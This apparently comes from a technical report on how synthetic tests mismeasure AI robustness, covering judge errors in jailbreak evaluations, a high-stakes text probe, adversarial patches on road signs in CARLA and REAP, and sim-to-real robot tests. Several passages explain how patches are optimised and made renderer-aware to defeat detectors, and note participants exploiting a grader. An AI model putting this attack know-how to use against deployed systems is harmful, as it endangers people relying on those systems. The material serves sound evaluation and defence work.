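As with the particle-jet taggers, a classifier can have a fairly high AUC and still perform poorly at a strict threshold. When the probe raised false alarms on 1% of low-stakes texts, it detected only 43% of high-stakes ones. The best of the much larger language models tested detected 55%. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, the probe would raise about 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones in 10,000 conversations. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter and having a more compute-intensive model check what it flags.

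Some false alarms came from short messages without context, such as "What's the schedule?" Single words triggered others. For example, the probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

The fall in AUC reflects more than the difference between synthetic and real text. One of the six outside datasets was synthetic, and the datasets differed from the generated training messages in subject and length. Their average lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 99 for the training messages. A probe trained on real text from one source might also do worse on text from another.

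A few examples from the intended setting helped considerably. Adding 32 texts from the outside datasets to the generated training data improved the probe, and with more of these texts the probe outperformed the best prompted language model on average. Even with 256 outside texts, a probe trained on both those and the generated messages did better than one trained on the outside texts alone.

The test on outside datasets may be easier than it looks, because GPT-4o also labelled those datasets and McKenzie and colleagues again removed ambiguous texts. The probe could have scored well partly by learning GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. To check the labels, team members rated 20 texts from each dataset. Their high-or-low labels agreed with GPT-4o's 87% of the time and with one another's 78% of the time. GPT-4o's labels are therefore reasonable, but the results give little evidence of how the probe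 would handle the borderline cases that a deployed detector would also receive.

### How a judge distorts a low failure rate

Suppose a judge catches every unsafe answer but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, the judge flags that 1% plus 5% of the remaining 99%, or 5.95% of all answers.

| True share of unsafe answers | Share the judge flags |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95% |
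| 2% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 14.5% |
| 60% | 62% |

The judge's errors make the lowest failure rate look about six times as high as it is but hardly change the highest, because a model that usually fails gives few safe answers to misjudge. They also make a defence that halves the failure rate from 2% to 1% appear to reduce it by only about a seventh.

In general, let θ be the true share of unsafe answers, t the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then

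p = tθ + f(1 − θ).

If the judge also misses some unsafe answers, it overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern for accuracy scores and recommends solving the equation for the true value:

θ = (p − f) / (t − f).

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead adjusts the pass mark. If a model must fail less than 1% of the time, the judge in the example should flag less than 5.95% of its answers.

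With either approach, people must check enough answers to estimate t and f, and they must check the most when failure rates are low. Suppose people check 200 safe answers and find that the judge flagged ten. The 95% range for f is then about 2% to 8%. If the judge still catches every unsafe answer, a measured rate of 5.95% could mean a true rate between zero and about 4%, while a measured rate of 62% would mean a true rate between 59% and 61%.

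Judges can be much worse than the one in this example. In *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that accept spoken requests, people checked 500 of the judge's verdicts. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers as unsafe, or 13.7%, and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. With these error rates, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would appear to fail 14.5% of the time.

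*SARSteer* argues that its judge flags too many answers as harmful, which if anything makes the defence look less effective than it is. This is right if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defence, because every measured difference then shrinks by about 15%. But the judge tended to flag safe answers just because they mentioned a dangerous topic. A defence that made the model avoid the topic would also reduce these false flags, so its benefit could look larger than it was.

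False flags add up when a test gives an attack several tries and counts it as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each safe answer, and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one of 20 safe answers 64% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that were harmful. Several success rates fell considerably, and in one comparison the attack that had looked strongest became the weakest. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

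Attackers can also influence the judge's errors. Sharma and colleagues used a judge that compared each answer with a list of details that an unprotected model would give. They found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in this grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. The test therefore probably understated how well the classifiers worked.

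### Random errors and systematic ones

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an automated judge's mistakes change the ranking of models. The benchmark includes 450 attack prompts for each of ten countries, written by language models in the local language and selected with the help of native speakers. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human reviewers on 82.9% of 700 answers. Choi and colleagues then simulated judge errors 1,000 times by randomly changing some labels, and the rankings remained stable.

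Random errors by a judge do little to change the order of the models. The average attack success rates of ten leading models ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. If these figures were exact and a judge then reversed 17% of its verdicts at random, the lowest rate would rise to about 19% and the second lowest, 5.9%, to about 21%, while the highest would fall to about 82%. With 4,500 answers per model, chance would typically move each figure by about half a point. The order would probably stay the same, even though the reported rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be nearly seven times its true rate.

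Systematic errors by the judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model fails 2% of the time and another 4%, but the first discusses dangerous topics at length before declining to help, so the judge wrongly flags 5% of its safe answers and only 1% of the second's. If the judge also catches every real failure, the measured failure rates are 6.9% and about 5%, and the safer model looks worse. Testing more answers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can become biased when a judge is more accurate on some parts of a test than on others, and it allows for separate error rates in each part.

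Choi and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 with two judges from other developers. On answers from five of the countries, the two judges agreed with human reviewers 80.3% and 84.2% of the time. Using several judges can reveal the quirks of one but not a bias they all share, just as comparing Pythia with Herwig can't reveal an error in both. Agreement rates also don't distinguish false flags from missed harm, which matters most for the safest models.

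The choice of prompts may introduce another systematic error. Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on one of three test models, two from OpenAI and one from Google. They acknowledge that this selection may affect the evaluated models differently. The attacks might, for example, work better on newer models from the same companies.

A verdict that an attack failed can be correct but still misleading about robustness, because the model may have failed to understand the request and given an irrelevant answer. Choi and colleagues counted irrelevant or incoherent answers separately for 27 models developed for particular countries. Seven of these models had attack success rates below 35%, and four of the seven gave such answers more often than they refused.

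## Adversarial patches: testing attacks and defences in simulation

Researchers can test a chatbot with exactly the text an attacker would send, but most tests of adversarial patches on road signs only simulate the physical conditions of an attack. A real patch has to work after it is printed and when a car's camera records it from different distances and in changing light.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that causes a vision model to miss or misclassify the object it is attached to. For example, a patch on a stop sign might cause a car's detector (a model that locates and classifies the objects in an image) to miss the sign or classify it as a speed limit sign. The patch covers only part of the object, but the attacker can usually choose its colours freely.

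To make a patch δ, an attacker starts with a random pattern and pastes it into many images x, varying its size, angle and brightness at random. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the pattern to reduce the average of

c(f(A(x, δ, t))),

where t is a random variation, A pastes the patch, f is the detector and c measures its confidence in the correct object. The variations are a simple simulation of the world. If they are unrealistic, the attacker may produce a weak patch, and a test with that patch will make the detector look robust.

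### Three ways to test a patch

The most realistic test is to print the patch, attach it to an object and photograph it. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues point out in *REAP* (2022) that this takes so long that samples are small, and that the angles, lighting and printers differ from paper to paper. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) adds that many papers present isolated successes, which don't show where a patch stops working.

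Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a patch fails in all of 20 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a simulated success rate of 12.1% for patches on vehicles seen from above. Its physical trials, with a diecast model under indoor lighting, gave only an upper bound of 13.3%, so the physical rate could match the simulated one or be far lower. The paper also found that much of the reported attack success in this setting comes from covering the vehicle, which any object of the same size would do. It recommends testing ordinary patches of that size as a control.

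It takes less work to paste the patch into existing photographs. A program can do this thousands of times, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. But in the simplest versions, the patch is an evenly lit square that can appear anywhere in the image, even where no object could carry it.

In a full simulation, a renderer generates the patch together with the rest of the scene, so researchers can place the camera and the patch wherever they like. However, building varied scenes takes a lot of work, and the detector may behave differently on a fully synthetic image than on a photograph.

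### CARLA and the GARD programme

CARLA is an open-source city-driving simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. Users can vary the weather, time of day and traffic, and the simulator supplies exact labels for everything its virtual cameras record.

In *Talk Proposal*, Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) say they turned to CARLA because they had needed to design, make and test physical attacks repeatedly. They had printed a T-shirt that made a detector classify its wearer as a bird. On a pedestrian in CARLA, the shirt's pattern still worked, but only from a limited range of camera positions. A pattern they designed inside CARLA worked from farther away.

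DARPA, the US defence research agency, later supported work with CARLA through its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and the usual simple measures of robustness might have little to do with security. The programme therefore planned to test defences in realistic scenarios. Its researchers released Armory, a testbed, and APRICOT, a set of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches.

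The patches in APRICOT are fixed, so researchers can't use it to test a defence against an attacker who adapts. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that generates new test data in CARLA. The user puts a green rectangle in the scene as a placeholder, and CARLA draws the patch on it during rendering. The patch therefore darkens in the shade like everything around it, whereas a patch pasted onto the image afterwards stays bright. Researchers can also repeat a scene and change only one condition.

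Liu and colleagues used this control to expose hidden assumptions in two defences. One removes the background of a video, including any patch on a wall. It worked with a still camera but failed when the camera moved slightly. The other looks for unusual colours and fine detail. After training on low-resolution images, it located the patch in a low-resolution image. In a high-resolution image, it also flagged many harmless areas, and in one case it pointed to the wrong place. These examples are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues left large-scale studies to later work.

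Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives scores for one simple defence, JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and so might damage a patch's pattern. The table shows results on the street-level test set, which has only 20 images. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

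| Input | Attack | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | JPEG, clean | JPEG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Robust DPatch | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Colour | Adversarial Patch | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.74 | Not available |
| Colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

JPEG compression made the colour-only detector worse, with or without an attack, but helped the one that also received depth measurements. With 20 images, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The colour-only detector has no score for JPEG compression against Adversarial Patch, which matters most because that attack was much the stronger one. The attack traces how each pixel of the patch affects the detector's output, and the JPEG program didn't allow this.

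CARLA's renderer causes the same tracing problem. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) report in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that GARD's seventh evaluation scored only patches pasted into finished CARLA images. They instead rendered the patches in CARLA, using 20 similar scenes. To get around the tracing problem, they measured the detector's error on the exact rendered image, but calculated the adjustments to the patch as if a simple change of perspective had produced that image. Earlier researchers had used this kind of approximation to break many defences.

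With a plain green rectangle in the scene, the detector's average precision was 44.7%. A patch made without accounting for the renderer lowered it only to 38.7%, while one made using the exact rendered images lowered it to zero. An evaluator who tried only the first patch could have concluded that the detector resists realistic attacks.

Xu and colleagues found a similar result with printed photographs, though they used only six. An ordinary attack that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 fooled a classifier on all six digital images, but the classifier still got three of the printouts right. They then printed and photographed the images after every adjustment and used the photographs to guide the next adjustment. The classifier got all six of these printouts wrong.

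In *CARLA-GEAR*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues built a separate tool that puts patches on CARLA's billboards and trucks, and used it to compare several defences on four vision tasks. The defences' performance varied with the simulated scene, so a good score in one scene is weak evidence that a defence will work in another. They recommend testing in scenes that closely resemble the intended setting.

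### REAP: simulated patches on real signs

Hingun and colleagues simulated only the patch and used real photographs for everything else. Their benchmark, REAP, contains 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, it includes the settings needed to draw any patch at the right angle and brightness.

To find the sign's angle, a program traces its outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it and picks four reference points. The program uses these points to calculate how a flat patch would look on the tilted sign. Triangular signs provide only three points, so for them it uses a simpler transformation. The researchers checked all the results and corrected errors by hand.

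To match the lighting, the program replaces each pixel value P of the patch with

αP + β.

Here β is the 20th percentile of the sign's own pixel values, and α is the 80th percentile minus β. If the two percentiles are 0.1 and 0.4 on a shaded sign, on a scale from 0 to 1, black parts of the patch become 0.1 and white parts 0.4, so the pattern keeps only 30% of its contrast. Because each sign has a single α and β, the method can't reproduce a shadow that falls across half the sign.

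Hingun and colleagues checked the method on 44 pairs of photographs from four scenes. Each pair showed a sign with and without a printed patch. They drew the patch onto the photograph without one and compared the result with the real patch. The error in the corners' positions was about a third lower with the full perspective method than with moving and scaling alone. The typical error in pixel values was 0.11. They had used the same photographs to choose the 20% setting, so the error on new photographs may be slightly larger. The check also compared only appearance, and a patch can look nearly right while losing details that matter to a detector.

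In the main experiment, the attacker knew the detector and made one patch for each type of sign. Hingun and colleagues tested three detectors, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. They compared REAP-S, a version of the benchmark with 11 types of sign, to a simpler synthetic test like those in much of the earlier work. In the simpler test, a program rotates one clean drawing of each type of sign by up to 15 degrees and places it at random over a photograph, without matching the lighting.

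The table shows the share of previously detected signs that the detector missed or misclassified after the attack. The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, and the large one is two pieces, each 10 by 20 inches.

| Detector | Small, synthetic | Small, REAP-S | Large, synthetic | Large, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
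| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The synthetic test overstated the attack's effectiveness in every case. It also missed much of the benefit of adversarial training. For YOLOF and the small patch, adversarial training cut the attack success rate by about a sixth in the synthetic test and by two thirds on REAP-S. For Faster R-CNN and the large patch, adversarial training seemed almost useless in the synthetic test but cut the success rate by more than a third on REAP-S.

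Without patches, the share of signs each detector missed differed by less than 2 percentage points between the two tests. A simulator can therefore have almost no sim-to-real gap on clean images and still misestimate an attack's effect by 60 percentage points.

The errors can also affect decisions about which model to use. Ordinary DINO resisted the small patch better than adversarially trained YOLOF in the synthetic test, but YOLOF resisted it better on REAP-S. Hingun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the two tests' success rates for individual types of sign.

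Lighting was the most important rendering step. Leaving it out raised the share of signs successfully attacked by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective had a smaller effect, and the position of the patch also mattered. Adding random colour changes or noise while making the patches hardly altered their success, so the attacks weren't weaker merely because the attacker hadn't prepared for changing conditions.

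Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are a smaller threat to road signs than researchers had believed. This is true of the small patch, but the large patch, close in size to those in earlier work, fooled all three ordinary detectors on more than 80% of signs. They argue that a patch that large would attract attention.

The near-perfect result for adversarially trained DINO should also be read with caution. On REAP-S it missed 6.1% of signs without a patch but only 1.1% with the small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to some of the training patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. They also made a separate patch for every sign, which raised the attack's success rate only to 2.7%, but they want further research before fully trusting the result.

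### Patches in reconstructed scenes

Each photograph in REAP shows a sign from one position, so it can't show when an attack would start or stop working as a car approaches. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) addressed this by reconstructing real scenes in 3D. The method represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs in space and fits them to photographs taken from different sides. A program can then render the scene from new positions.

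Adding a patch is harder because the attack specifies the patch's appearance from only one position. New blobs could reproduce that view while floating in front of the object, and the patch would then look detached from the side. AdvScene therefore fits a plane to the object's visible surface and keeps the new blobs close to it. It also compares views of the scene from other positions with the original reconstruction and penalises changes outside the patch.

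To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and attached them to seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took an average of about 305 photographs of each scene, estimated the camera's position for every photograph with a patch, and rendered the reconstructed scene from that position. For comparison, they pasted the patch into the rendered scene after adjusting its shape for the camera's position. They gave all the images to the classifier they had designed the patches for.

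| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
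| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% consistency with the physical photographs for AdvScene and 93.54% for pasting. These figures are 100% minus the difference between the overall success rates, so they don't measure agreement on individual images. A program that ignored the images and reported success at random 45% of the time would also score above 99%.

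The overall figure understates pasting's error because its overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Pasting overstated attack success by 60 percentage points in close, oblique views, where the pasted patch remained too easy to see, and understated it in most other views. When each combination of distance and angle counts equally, the average error was 19 points for pasting and 6 for AdvScene.

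The printed patches almost never worked in close, oblique views, but they succeeded in two thirds of equally oblique views at one to three metres, so the angle alone can't explain the failures. With only seven objects, different objects may have dominated different rows of the table.

AdvScene was much less accurate beyond 3 metres, where it overestimated attack success by about 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the object's small size in the image, which makes errors in the reconstruction and the estimated camera position matter more. They treat the comparison with printed patches as a calibration and restrict their main conclusions to shorter distances. This is a serious limitation for road signs, which a car has to recognise from much farther away.

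How well defences work also depends on the viewpoint. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, printed 30 patches designed to hide people from detectors and took 540 photographs at different distances, angles and light levels. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with average precision 30–50% lower than at other angles. They worked better in brighter light, where the attacks were also weaker. An average over all these conditions could hide poor performance in the ones an attacker would choose.

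### Failures that a simulation missed

REAP and AdvScene measure whether a model misjudges an image, but misjudging one image doesn't necessarily make a vehicle fail. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) compared complete runs of a small wheeled robot in simulation and in the real world. A neural network steered the robot around a taped track using images from its camera.

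The attack adds random noise to the camera images in up to ten small circles, covering less than 10% of the pixels. A search program looked for circles that changed the steering as much as possible across 51 varied images. Sohail and colleagues tried 600 of these perturbations in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, and selected 60 to test on the real robot, half of which had driven the simulated robot off the track. They ran each one twice in simulation and once on the real robot, then compared both simulated runs with the real one.

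| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on it | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated robot left the track, the real one did too in 95% of comparisons. But of the 86 comparisons in the table where the real robot left the track, the simulated one did too in only 58, or 67%. The table counts each real run twice, so these 86 comparisons represent 43 real failures. The 28 misses are simulated runs in which the robot stayed on the track, and they could come from as few as 14 perturbations.

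In 28 of the 59 comparisons where the simulated robot stayed on the track (47%), the real one left it. This share is the most relevant to safety, and it is higher than the overall miss rate suggests. For these perturbations, a successful simulated run was therefore weak evidence of safety.

The 67% also depends on how Sohail and colleagues chose the sample. If only one perturbation in ten had driven the simulated robot off the track, and the 95% and 47% had stayed the same, simulation would have caught only about 18% of the real failures. If seven in ten had done so, it would have caught about 82%.

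Sohail and colleagues suggest that the misses were caused by friction, lighting, sensor noise or other differences between the simulator and the world. The simulated track was also a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the robot less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues use this difference to explain why the real robot usually failed sooner, and it may also explain some of the misses. Simulating the U-shaped track would help separate these causes. The study also defined leaving the track differently in the two environments, and a single real run can't show how much the outcome varies by chance.

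Even so, the simulation was useful for judging severity. Among perturbations that caused failures in both environments, those that acted faster in simulation also tended to act faster on the real robot, with a correlation of 0.62.

### Overstated and missed attacks

When a system fails in simulation, engineers can print the patch or run the perturbation on the real robot, and a single failure there proves that the system is vulnerable. If they find no failures in simulation, they have no specific attack to test on the robot. A thousand random simulated runs without a failure imply, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3% for similar runs in the same simulator. This limit doesn't apply to conditions the simulator can't produce, or to deliberate attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose conditions at random.

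Simulation can therefore reveal failures but can't certify that there are none. Odunlami and colleagues' theorem about synthetic data also implies this. Physical tests can't cover every condition either, but they include physical effects that the simulator's designers left out.

When a simulator overstates an attack, developers may adopt a weak or slow defence that the system doesn't need. One of the defences in Zheng and colleagues' comparison took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car. The REAP results show that an exaggerated attack can also defeat a defence that would be useful against a realistic one.

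An attack can also be real but matter less than its success rate suggests. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the location of a sign once they detect it, so hiding the sign in later images may have no effect. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures collisions and completed routes as well as the detector's errors.

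A weak defence can look sufficient when a simulated test fails to reveal an attack that would defeat it. The simulator may lack the physical effect that causes the failure, or the researchers may have used a poor attack, like the patches designed without accounting for CARLA's renderer. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks designed against a particular defence could substantially bypass existing defences. A test with fixed patches does not include such attacks, however realistic the rendering.

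Unrealistic patches can also be too easy to defend against. A pasted patch that stays bright in the shade might be easier to find and remove than a printed one, which would blend in better. Even with rendered patches, the pattern matters. In CARLA, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) tested two defences trained to find and remove patches. They removed noisy patterns perfectly but failed to detect one that resembled a mosaic of its surroundings.

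Finding the patch also doesn't guarantee that the detector will recover. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on digital images, NAPGuard was best at locating patches, but NutNet left the fewest successful attacks despite being only average at locating them. Zheng and colleagues recommend judging a defence by how well the detector finds the attacked object. A defence's worst score matters too. Three defences had almost the same average precision, about 76%, when averaged over 11 detectors and many attacks, but their lowest scores were 56%, 47% and 41%.

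The same simulation overstated the success of pasted patches in close, oblique views and understated it from straight ahead. Correcting these errors with real control samples, as physicists do for jet taggers, would therefore require separate factors for different distances and angles.

Developers can look for both errors by printing and testing a random sample of the patches that failed in simulation, as well as some that succeeded. If they print only the strongest simulated patches, they can find attacks that the simulation overstated, but never those that work physically and failed in simulation.

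## Whether synthetic test images rank models correctly

Developers often use a test to choose between models rather than to predict how well each will do. A synthetic test with badly wrong scores can still be useful for this if it puts the models in the right order. Suppose four classifiers have the following accuracy on photographs and on two synthetic tests.

| Classifier | Photographs | Synthetic test 1 | Synthetic test 2 |
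|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 71% | 89% |
| B | 90% | 66% | 91% |
| C | 85% | 58% | 86% |
| D | 78% | 40% | 77% |

Test 1 has poor absolute agreement with the photographs, since its scores are too low by 27.5 points on average. But its rank agreement is perfect, because it puts all six pairs of classifiers in the right order. Test 2 is off by only 1.5 points on average, yet it puts B ahead of A. A developer who relied on test 2 would choose the wrong classifier, but would lose only two points of accuracy.

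Ranking models on synthetic images can favor one that does much worse on real images. In the 2019 spacecraft challenge, the team with the best score on renderings had more than three times the runner-up's error on photographs.

### Corrupted photographs and effective robustness

Researchers often rank image classifiers by robustness using ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs. For each type of corruption, they add up a classifier's errors at all five severities and divide the total by that of AlexNet, an early neural network. The classifier's score is the average of these ratios over the fifteen types, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

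This score mostly follows ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich list seven networks, and in 19 of the 21 possible pairs, the network with fewer errors on clean photographs also had the better corruption score. When they measured only how much corruption increased each network's errors, the newer networks were hardly more robust than AlexNet.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated robustness from accuracy more carefully. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including artificial changes to photographs and several sets of new, unaltered photographs. For each new set, they used 78 ordinary models to fit a curve β, which predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the original test. The effective robustness of a model f is

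ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the original test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new photographs.

Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the original test get 70% on the new photographs, and those with 90% get 80%. A model that goes from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of +5 points. One that goes from 90% to 76% has −4 points but is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs. Effective robustness therefore doesn't show which model to use. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new photographs that a defence produces. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and a relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than expected between easy and difficult frames, but they were less accurate on both than the undefended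 model.

Taori and colleagues tested whether models' robustness to artificial image changes predicts their robustness to natural ones. They compared robustness to corruptions and to adversarial attacks with effective robustness on new photographs. The table shows the correlations for models with a robustness defence or extra training data, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none.

| New photographs | Corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
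|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (collected in the same way as ImageNet) | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to synthetic corruptions was a moderately good predictor of robustness on video frames, but almost useless as a predictor for the other two sets. Training on more varied data was the only method that improved effective robustness on several sets of photographs, and it didn't always work. For example, one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2.

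Corrupted images could still put models in the right order of accuracy despite these correlations, because effective robustness leaves out ordinary accuracy, which accounts for most of the ranking. Among the ordinary models, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so a developer choosing between them wouldn't need corrupted images. There was also little left to predict on ImageNetV2, where even the best of the highly accurate models beat the curve by only about two points.

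### What later studies changed

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern on many other datasets. After rescaling the accuracies, they could predict a model's accuracy on new satellite images from its accuracy on the original ones with an R² of 0.984, where 1 is a perfect fit. For pose-estimation models trained on rendered objects and tested on renderings with different lighting and textures, R² was 0.975.

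The pattern has exceptions that matter to anyone who relies on such a ranking. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog followed it closely, but accuracy on images with Gaussian noise did not. In tumour detection on tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new one.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can even reverse. Noisy data and many irrelevant features can together be enough to make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on new data. They proved a lower bound on the error in such cases for linear classifiers.

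Some evidence about artificial corruptions is more favourable. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that assign every pixel of a street photograph to a class such as road or pedestrian. They compared scores on artificially corrupted photographs with scores on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They found an overall correlation of 0.759 and concluded that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models.

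Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, however, so part of the agreement probably arises because better models do better on everything. The results for individual conditions fit this explanation. Artificial snow predicted scores in real snow well (0.867), but artificial fog predicted scores in real fog poorly (0.349), and much worse than artificial frost did (0.680). If physical resemblance explained the correlations, artificial fog should have been the better predictor. Artificial changes in brightness predicted scores at night poorly (0.270).

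Another problem, as *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out, is that the huge collections of web images used to train newer models already contain noise, blur and compression errors. A model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen such corruptions before, and recent models' scores have bunched together near the top. *LAION-C* proposes a benchmark with six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles that are themselves pictures. Among nine models trained on web images, scores on this benchmark had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks. The best models tested matched or beat the best of 19 people.

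A wider spread makes models easier to tell apart, but it doesn't make their order more relevant to ordinary use. For example, a car's camera will never record a street made of tiny pictures. Li and colleagues intend the distortions to stand in for unforeseen conditions, but they didn't test whether the models rank in the same order under natural conditions.

### Changing an image gradually

A text-to-image model can add snow that lies on objects and changes the whole scene, which a simple corruption program can't do. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) used a text-to-image model to test more than 40 classifiers on 14 changes, six to the weather and eight to the style, such as turning a photograph into a painting.

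For each combination of change and class, they trained an adapter, a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights. The generator runs with weights θ + s·a, where θ is the original weights and a is the adjustments, and raising s from 0 to 2.5 strengthens the change. They switched the adapter off for the first quarter of the generation steps, when the picture's layout forms, so the object stays roughly the same as, for example, the snow gets deeper.

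A strong adapter can also destroy the object, and a classifier that then fails to recognize it hasn't made a mistake, so Dünkel and colleagues had to remove such pictures. Their filter uses two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, to compare each picture with a description of its class and with the unchanged version. It discards pictures that fail at least two of four checks. To set and test the filter, they generated 24,000 pictures with snow or a cartoon style and had people label the 2,700 difficult ones. The filter removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed their class and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A filter that used only CLIP removed 90% and 36%, respectively. The good pictures that are wrongly removed tend to be hard ones, so losing them makes every classifier look more robust.

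The final benchmark contains 192,168 of the 420,000 generated pictures. In a random sample of 300, people found three that didn't show their class. That suggests an error rate of about 1%, although with such a small sample it could be nearly 3%. The strength setting is less reliable. People could clearly identify the intended change in only 24% of pictures at s = 1 and in 84% at s = 2.5.

For some image changes, the ranking of the classifiers depended on how strong the change was. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other classifiers at low strength and more at high strength. With the cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every strength. Dünkel and colleagues found similar reversals when they varied the strength of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so the effect isn't limited to generated images.

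Their full results, averaged over all 14 changes, include a clear example.

| Classifier | No change | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 | Average of six strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 92% | 88% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 88% | 84% | 79% | 87% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 81% | 86% |

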